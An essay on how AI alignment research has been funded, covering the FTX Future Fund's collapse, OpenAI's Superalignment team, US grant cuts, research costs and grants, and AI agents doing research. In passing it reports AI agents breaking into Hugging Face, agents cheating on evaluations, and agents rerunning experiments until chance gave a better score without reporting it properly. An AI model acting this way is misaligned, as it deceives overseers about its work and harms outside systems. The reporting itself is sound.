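In 2020 Gavin Leech argued that people who worried about advanced AI were overlooking much of the useful work. At the time they often called the field tiny, citing estimates such as $9 million a year. Leech compared "EA safety" with the rest of academic AI. EA safety was named after effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible and has funded much alignment research. Leech counted the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as EA safety, along with university centres devoted to the problem. The argument was therefore about people who contribute without trying to, and "academia" is a slightly misleading name for them.

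Leech estimated that there were between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and that the relevant share of their work was

relevant share = C × O × L + S × L

where C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, O is the part of it that also helps with the safety of present systems, S is the share that works on present safety directly, and L is the part of present safety work that will still help with much more advanced AI. Suppose C is 80%, O is 5%, S is 2% and L is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.6%, or 540 people out of 90,000. Leech treated such work as 80% less useful than deliberate work, which leaves the equivalent of 108 people. One review of the movement's output in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers, so on these numbers the two groups contributed about equally.

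But nobody knows L. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 108 people to 11. Leech said not to trust the outputs, and later said the post's numbers were probably wrong but its argument was sound.

The critics mostly attacked the discount. One thought that deliberate safety researchers had done about 70% of the valuable work, because people working on something else will seldom solve alignment's central problems. Leech had listed nine useful academic results from two decades, then named two from the movement in a single year that seemed more important. Another reader said that working without the right goal might reduce a project's usefulness by 10% or by 98%. A third pointed out that much academic research also makes AI more capable, which could cancel its benefit to safety.

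Leech also predicted that ordinary academic incentives might eventually produce far more safety research than the movement. By number of papers, something like this has happened. In the July 2026 classification, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to one of the listed safety organizations or funders, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the team could check. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, while the number without a link grew about two hundredfold. These counts don't measure value, since a paper that adds 1% to a benchmark score counts as much as the one that introduced DPO.

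Judging by the nine cases, Leech was right about the methods that make today's models behave. Linear probes, the mathematics of sparse coding and much of RLHF came from people with other purposes. But the critics have the better case on how to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors, because debate and assistance games came from people who were working on that problem directly.

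A milder argument for universities does not depend on who had the ideas. *The role of academia in AI safety* says that publishing gives researchers the quick, critical feedback they need, and that academia provides mentors. The scrambled-weights test for attribution maps is a good example of such criticism. But some of the most damaging results about sparse autoencoders came from a company and first appeared in a blog post, so researchers can also get such criticism without peer review.

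### Would the companies have found the ideas anyway?

Even if universities had an idea first, that doesn't show that the companies needed them, because someone else may have been about to come up with the same idea.

The best evidence that someone else would have found an idea is that two groups had it at the same time, as happened with activation patching in 2020 and with sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023. If one group in either pair had given up, the field would have lost very little time. Other ideas, such as the linear probe, were simple enough that a competent company team would surely have reinvented them. The Bradley-Terry formula is close to what any statistician would write down for a choice between two options, and OpenAI would have needed some version of the penalty for drifting away from the original model anyway.

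DPO is a stronger example of a university's contribution. OpenAI published the key equation in 2019, four years before a Stanford group used it to derive DPO. Companies had the equation, the data and a use for the result throughout that time, but they also had engineers who could make the older method work, so the Stanford group had more reason to look for something simpler. The four-year gap is less significant because few people were training language models with the older method before 2022. Someone at a company might well have found DPO by 2025.

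Any one of these papers could probably have come from someone else, usually another academic or a company researcher who had trained on public grants. It is much harder to imagine the companies doing without public research altogether. They could have replaced the linear probe in an afternoon, but not the statistics, control theory and neuroscience behind these methods, or the universities that taught their staff.

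Universities might have done some of the companies' work themselves. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, points out that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, since training a language model then took only a handful of graphics processors, but OpenAI made it in 2018. A university could also have afforded the 2017 preference experiment, and in time one would probably have done something similar. InstructGPT is different, because no university had such a large model or customers' requests to train it on.

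Of the nine techniques, assistance games are the one companies were least likely to have developed on their own. RLHF already worked, so they had little reason to look for an alternative. Without Berkeley and its funders, the idea might have stayed a few pages of theory. No company yet uses it in released models, so it is too early to say what would have been lost.

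## What happened when funders changed course

Three large funders of research have abruptly changed course since 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX's charity collapsed, OpenAI broke up a team it had promised a fifth of its computing, and the US government cancelled grants and tried to cut its main science agency by more than half. How well the research survived depended partly on what the researchers lost. Another donor can replace money, but only the owner can give access to a private model, and only an employer can let its staff publish what they find at work.

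### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, for work on advanced AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. By September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November, with FTX unable to repay its customers, the fund's staff resigned, warning that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

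People still waiting for their grants lost them. Those who already had the money could have to return it, because US bankruptcy law can let a failed company's estate take back payments from the two years before it filed if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. A grant brings no such return, and all of the fund's grants fell within the two-year period because it had existed for only nine months.

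The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, decided to return its $1.25 million in FTX money without waiting for a demand, because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of charities linked to effective altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate also went to court to get records of $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety.

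Anthropic had received far more, about $500 million, the largest sum that FTX put into an organization working on AI safety. Anthropic kept the money because FTX had bought shares in the company, which the bankruptcy estate could sell instead. The estate sold them in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion.

Within days, Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it. Its own finances were also strained, because its main donors' fortune was largely in Facebook shares, which had fallen sharply that year. It paused most new commitments on long-term risks and resumed in January 2023 with a higher standard for grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered quick decisions to people in the same position. Replacement funding could be much smaller. The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for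 a single essay that changed its views on AI, while Open Philanthropy's contest the following year offered $225,000 in total.

Some research continued with little visible delay. The 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and colleagues appeared ten months after the collapse, with support from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. But publications understate the damage, because projects that never started produced no papers. The rescue also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which helps explain why its name appears in so many later acknowledgements.

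Two members of the fund's small staff moved to AI companies. Avital Balwit went to Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which set a goal of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 preference paper, led the team. They did not expect RLHF to be enough, because it relies on people being able to judge what a system does. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. To check their methods, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether their tests detected them.

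OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing it had secured to date, over four years. This fixed the amount at the level of July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI's computing grew. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total, or 0.5% if spread over four years at five units a year.

In December 2023 OpenAI and former Google head Eric Schmidt also offered $10 million to outsiders. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists awards of $100,000 to $2 million for university laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and $150,000 fellowships for graduate students, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, Schmidt's philanthropy provided at least half the money,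 which would put OpenAI's share at $5 million or less.

The team published its best-known experiment the same month. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, to simulate people supervising a system smarter than they are. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and with a modified training loss it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

By then the team was short of computing power. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20%. It had a share of the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. One of the six said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly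 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. On either account, the team depended on the goodwill of a few managers despite the public promise.

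Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the work into its wider research. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead similar work, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, the lead author of TRPO, took charge of alignment research at OpenAI and then left for Anthropic in August. That month, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left.

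Some of the team's work came out after it closed. OpenAI published its dictionary of GPT-4 features in June, with Leike and Sutskever among the authors. Grants that OpenAI had already awarded to outside researchers also continued to support work at universities. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind posted that June, acknowledges a Superalignment Fast Grant.

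The people who left OpenAI could take their ideas and skills with them, but they lost access to its models. This mattered less for those who went to Anthropic, which had comparable models. A university could have offered them a salary and an open-weight model, but not the latest version of GPT-4.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered the criticism by saying that safety work needed a tight feedback loop with the models under development. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously while accepting that critics had reason for doubt. The history of RLHF partly supports Altman and Brockman, since the method improved when its developers could try it on the company's best models. Their argument is weaker for research on systems that don't exist yet, which was the reason for having a separate team.

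### More reorganizations

OpenAI closed another group, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The group had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a charity. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the company let members look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. The group's leader, Miles Brundage, also left and later founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

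In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the lead author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The reorganization was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

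A dispute followed in August over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides agree on how the work is now organized. Senior staff in existing teams handle biological and cyber risks separately, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

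Each of these changes made it harder for outsiders to tell how much of OpenAI's budget goes to long-term research. A company can announce that it is closing a research programme, as Google DeepMind more or less did with sparse autoencoders, or it can let other teams absorb the programme without ever saying that it has stopped. The changes alone do not show that OpenAI does less safety work than it did in 2023, and it may well do more, since it has many more models to test.

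### Cuts in Washington

The US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned that month. By early summer the agency had ended more than 1,500 grants, originally worth over $1 billion. It said they no longer matched its priorities, and singled out work on diversity and misinformation. Science education lost the most. The agency at first offered 1,000 graduate research fellowships, about half the usual number, and added 500 in June.

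The administration then asked Congress to cut the agency's budget for 2026 from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion, or by 57%. In January 2026 Congress gave it $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3%. Courts also reversed some of the earlier decisions. When the agency suspended about 300 grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, worth $108 million, a federal judge ordered it to restore them within weeks. The people whom FTX had promised grants and the Superalignment team had no comparable authority to appeal to.

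The proposed budget spared AI, but cuts to other fields could still have hurt alignment research, because some of its techniques build on work in those fields. The mathematics of sparse autoencoders came from vision research that the National Institute of Mental Health supported, and activation patching draws heavily on epidemiology. A budget that protected only AI would not have protected the research behind either technique. The administration also proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health, the mental health institute's parent, by about 40%, and Congress rejected that cut as well.

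The fellowships may matter sooner. National Science Foundation fellowships supported Bradley Knox during work on TAMER, Robin Jia during work on misleading sentences, and Ethan Perez, who later worked on red teaming and *Constitutional AI*. The agency could not have predicted which students would do such work. If a smaller intake leads one of their successors into another profession, nobody will be able to identify the research that person would have done. Even research that goes ahead takes time to be used. Isenson found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, which suggests that any damage from 2025 would mostly show up in the 2030s.

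The government also changed the purpose of its US AI Safety Institute, which was founded within NIST in 2023 and had made Christiano its head of AI safety. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

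That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, to examine AI from rival countries, and to oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies. The center continued testing, and a few months later it found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But a researcher who wanted to study how to supervise a more capable system had less reason to apply there.

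### Permission to publish

Companies have become more careful about what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release results that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In December Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after concluding that its economic research was becoming advocacy for the company. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of that research.

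The history of DPO shows how such rules might hinder outside research. If OpenAI and Anthropic had not released their comparison data, the Stanford researchers would have had to collect their own. Companies also have the most reason to withhold techniques that improve their products, so a new technique like RLHF would be less likely to appear in a conference paper today than in 2017.

But companies still publish unwelcome findings about safety. Google DeepMind released its negative results on sparse autoencoders within weeks of the newspaper's report, and Anthropic has described reckless behaviour by its own models. Outsiders cannot measure what the companies withhold, so the number of published papers is a poor guide to how strict the rules are.

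Talking to other organizations can be riskier for staff than publishing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

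In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute that the policies were clear, saying OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation. Balesni had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. They say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept managers informed. They ask OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety groups, because their former colleagues now have to guess.

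Nobody outside OpenAI can judge who is right about the dismissals without seeing the documents. Either way, colleagues who are unsure of the rules will probably share less. OpenAI had already dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which Aschenbrenner described as sharing a document with three outside researchers for comment. All three people dismissed in 2026 had worked elsewhere in the field before joining OpenAI: Wang at the UK AI Security Institute, Balesni at Apollo Research, and Korbak at Anthropic. Knowledge of alignment has usually spread through people who move between organizations like this.

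OpenAI has meanwhile opened one official channel for outside evaluators. In September Altman promised them access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce as the first participants, and sets out rules for working on site, settling disputes and publishing results. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The pilot still gives outsiders access that a grant cannot buy, but OpenAI decides how much they see.

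### Commercial pressure

Altman told the court in Musk's case that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only by becoming a for-profit, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports. OpenAI's investors expect a return, and the company is now preparing to sell shares to the public.

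OpenAI has little money to spare. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, much the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Fortune (December 2026) in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...". OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (The Next Web, November 2026) puts its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. On those figures, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Research that will not help a product for several years has to compete for chips with models that customers would pay to use now.

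Outside grants are a much smaller expense for OpenAI. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the British government's grant programme and let others choose the projects. OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year, or about $7.5 million every 80 minutes. It also supplies access to its models for university research on AI safety funded by Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded. If OpenAI needed to cut spending, it would save far more by limiting its own researchers' computing than by ending this support.

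There is a good argument that commercial pressure favours alignment. With InstructGPT, preference training improved the product more than a great deal of extra computing did. Businesses also won't trust an agent that deletes another team's files and hides it. OpenAI's safety teams had been through three years of upheaval, yet its GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's December test. Gray Swan's ties to OpenAI are a reason for some caution, but the result is what one would expect if customers were paying for reliability.

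This argument is strongest for faults that customers can see. RLHF, DPO and probes that need little compute help to sell a model or keep it out of trouble, and companies adopted them without outside pressure. Debate and assistance games have not yet offered a similar advantage. A company that cared only about sales would still pay people to stop its agents deleting files, but it would have much less reason to study how to supervise a system whose mistakes neither customers nor staff could recognize.

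## What alignment research costs and who can pay for it

Alignment research with no early commercial use depends heavily on outside money, and the amount it needs varies widely. A theorist working on debate needs little more than a salary, while a team retraining a large model needs many expensive chips and a copy of the model.

### What the work needs

Most projects spend more on people than on anything else. A graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation pays a student $37,000 a year and gives the university another $16,000. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives $150 an hour as the rate for human researchers in a study at Anthropic, or about $270,000 for a year of 1,800 hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, enough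 to fund 28 of those fellowships for a year.

Universities probably find engineers harder to keep than theorists. A theorist can publish a proof, but an engineer who builds software for someone else's experiment gets less academic credit and could earn far more at a company.

Human judgement costs more when it requires expertise. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could pay people the minimum wage to compare video clips. Chen and colleagues wanted ideas for fixing faults in language models, so they recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours each. If everyone used the full time, the 30 ideas cost about $34,000. Judgements will get more expensive as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to make them.

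Chip prices change often, so the estimates here assume $3 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia chip that many research groups rent. Chen and colleagues trained each of their small models for about half an hour on the slightly newer H200, which costs a couple of dollars. OpenRSI, an open research community that tests AI agents on model development, lists 20,864 H100-hours for one run of further training on a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, which would cost about $63,000. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on the A100, an older chip, to search automatically for ways past the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 models. Even at $1 an hour, this one part of the testing would have cost more than $700,000.

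Money alone does not buy access to a closed model. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it send requests to the model, to a "railfree" version and to a version that showed its unedited written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Few university researchers get this much access. But METR did not get the model's weights, so it could not have trained a probe on the model's internal activity or patched that activity.

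To study how a fault develops during training, researchers also need copies of the model from earlier stages. EleutherAI and Ai2 publish such copies for their open models, but frontier companies generally keep theirs private.

### Three projects

A theory paper is the cheapest of the three. Suppose three computer scientists each spend a third of a year on a new result about debate, and each costs a university $150,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads. The paper costs $150,000, and computing adds almost nothing.

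An interpretability study on a small open-weight model costs more, mainly because it takes longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The agents used hundreds of chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, 500 chip-hours would cost $1,500, while two researchers working for a year would cost $300,000. Training a large set of sparse autoencoders, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope, is an expensive exception.

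A serious study that retrains a large model might need 20 runs of the size OpenRSI describes, because researchers have to compare several methods and repeat runs to rule out luck. The computing would cost about $1.25 million, and four engineers at $270,000 each would bring the total to about $2.3 million. The result would still apply to an open-weight model, not to the latest one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

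A company can do some of this with little data. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored close to the version Anthropic released on the ten faults they measured. Published recipes for open-weight models use at least 100 times as much data in the corresponding stages. The researchers point out that these ten faults are only a small part of alignment. But a university group could easily write 2,400 examples, so its main obstacle would be getting the early version of Claude.

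### Grants on offer

Open Philanthropy, the best-known private funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, can pay for all three kinds of project. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months in 2025. Applicants could ask for anything from a quick payment for model use to the start-up costs of a new research organization. That would pay for more than 260 theory papers at the price above, or 17 retraining projects.

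Coefficient Giving also has a programme to help more people enter the field. Its grants average around $300,000 and often last several years, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Capacity building to address risks from transformative AI*. A separate call, open until February 2026, offered $8 million to $10 million. Coefficient Giving judged those proposals mainly on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could affect high-stakes decisions, so few alignment theorists would have been strong candidates.

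The British government has organized the broadest coalition of funders. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million and a first round of more than £27 million for over 60 projects. The average grant, about £450,000 ($600,000), would cover a few theory papers or a two-year interpretability study but only about a quarter of the retraining project. Grantees can also get free computing and advice from the institute's staff. The computing includes up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to CIFAR, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Anthropic as another source.

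The UK AI Security Institute received over 800 applications for this money from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and about one in 13 succeeded. When it announced the first grants, the UK government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The institute now says that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

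One of the project's backers, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a British agency loosely modelled on DARPA. It set aside £59 million for its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. The plan resembles the security kernel that Anderson's panel wanted in 1972, because it relies on a checking system that people can prove correct.

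The National Science Foundation's main programme on the subject, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, was much smaller. It offered $20 million in 2023 and 2024, some of it from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In August 2025 the agency promised a larger sum, $75 million, for a project led by Ai2 to build open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. The project should give alignment researchers more open models to study, though alignment is not its purpose.

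Schmidt Sciences makes grants of a similar size to the Alignment Project's. Its joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, closed in August 2026 and offered up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in the other, for one or two years. Schmidt Sciences lets universities charge no more than 10% for indirect costs such as buildings and administration, while many American universities charge the government more than 50%. On $500,000 of direct research spending, a university with a 55% rate would receive another $275,000 from the government but only $50,000 from Schmidt Sciences, and would have to find the other $225,000 itself. The cap means more of the grant goes to research, but it gives the university less reason to want the grant.

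The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon outspend all of them. Fortune (2026) reported its pledge of $1 billion in March, which followed a commitment of $25 billion. The $1 billion is to be spent over a year on several programmes, including medical research and the effects of AI on jobs. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation is completing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Model safety is one of four areas in that programme, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and young people.

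If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's first round. The Foundation has not published how the money is divided, so model safety's actual share could be much larger or smaller. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the programme, describes technical alignment as critical but "only one part of the puzzle".

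### Money from AI companies

A large part of this money comes from AI companies or from people who own shares in them. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or 21%. Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS also contributed, so the companies' share is higher, but the published figures do not show by how much. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

The philanthropists' connections are less direct. Good Ventures gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Schmidt Sciences' money comes largely from Eric Schmidt's years at Google. Moskovitz and Schmidt both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors. Its AI governance fund draws on more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants.

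Only ARIA and the National Science Foundation depend mainly on taxes. Good Ventures helped the foundation pay for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and Nvidia is paying for half of the foundation's Ai2 project. Nobody can combine all these budgets into a single percentage, because they cover different years and some include work unrelated to alignment.

Who pays for the research matters partly because a funder may want particular results. The OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models, although it would lose money if the tests damaged OpenAI's business. Granted AI notes that the Foundation's board shares members with the company's. A separate panel could make this conflict manageable, but not eliminate it, by choosing the grants and protecting the researchers' right to publish.

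A less obvious danger is a fall in the value of AI companies. Several of these funders would have less money at once, just as the companies were looking for savings in their own research. Public budgets can fall too, but for different reasons, so having both public and private funders makes it less likely that all of them will cut back at the same time.

### Shared computers and Chinese models

Sharing equipment lets researchers do more with a small grant. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which began with $9 million from the National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models running for other researchers to use. David Bau, who co-wrote the 2022 study of where GPT stores facts, leads it. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to a machine that already has the model loaded. That machine reads or changes the model's activity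 at the places the researcher chose, then sends back the results.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, slightly more than ten H100s can hold. Keeping it loaded on two standard eight-chip machines would cost about $420,000 a year at $3 per chip-hour. Few groups need it all day, so sharing one copy saves each of them most of that cost. The facility is best suited to probing and patching, and doesn't provide the computing needed to retrain such a model.

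In January 2024, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the US national AI research resource with other agencies and companies. Researchers apply to it for computing time, data and access to models. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version. The pilot has relied partly on gifts, including $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Alignment researchers have to compete for its computing time with researchers in other fields, such as climate science and drug development.

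Neither facility can open a model that its owner keeps closed, and the best open-weight models increasingly come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that most of the capable ones are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity skills, which makes them useful substitutes for models that outsiders cannot examine.

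Researchers who work with small models can still choose between developers. Chen and colleagues studied three of their ten faults in Alibaba's Qwen and the other seven in models from Microsoft, Meta, Google and Ai2. OpenRSI's Qwen model has fewer alternatives of its size.

American politicians may soon restrict the use of Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released the results of a seven-month inquiry (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The inquiry examined companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, not laboratories. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and starting an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

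These proposals are not yet law, and their effect on research would depend on their wording. The National Science Foundation mostly awards grants, but DARPA and the armed forces often use contracts, and defence money supported many of the techniques in this history. A university with a DARPA contract might therefore have to stop using Qwen.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars of computing. That gives the chairmen a reasonable case for caution, but it is also a good reason to let researchers study such models, and the chairmen themselves want the government to evaluate them systematically.

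China could also cut off the supply itself. The same document mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the strongest Chinese models are unlikely to remain free to download. Researchers could still repeat old experiments on the copies they have, but those copies would soon be a poor guide to the latest systems.

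### AI agents as cheap labour

If AI agents could do alignment research, small grants would buy much more of it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment is "bottlenecked by human researchers". They gave agents a version of a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team studied in 2023, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two models this training closed. According to Anthropic, two human researchers reached 23% in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. However, the methods did not carry over to production models, according to a summary in uptospeed's *Import AI 454*.

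Chen and colleagues' agents were cheaper still, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of training. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They took an average of six hours to beat the best human ideas, at a total cost of about $120, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. Unlike the people, the agents could revise their ideas after seeing their scores, which gave them a big advantage. A monitoring system caught cheating in 2.4% of runs, and the team excluded those results.

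The whole search was cheap by academic standards. Fifty agents working for 48 hours would cost $9,600, and training some 1,600 small models for half an hour each would add about $2,400. Evaluating the models and paying the human participants would cost extra. Universities can therefore already afford to use agents to work on faults that a benchmark measures well.

AI agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished papers, one of them written partly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in model use, and additional computing resources. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The original researchers then scored the agents' papers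 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

Each agent spent less than half its budget, so money was not the limiting factor. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research. This test is small and imperfect because it covered only two questions and the judges knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

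*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a clearer standard. Each of two models had 3,000 chip-hours, worth about $9,000 at $3 an hour, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical runs until one scored better by chance, neither reported this properly, and Epoch's staff had to check everything.

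Checking an agent's results could use up most of the money it saves. At the rates in Chen and colleagues' study, one hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 37 hours of an agent's. If an agent works for a day and a researcher needs five hours to check whether the result is real, the agent costs $96 and the researcher costs $750.

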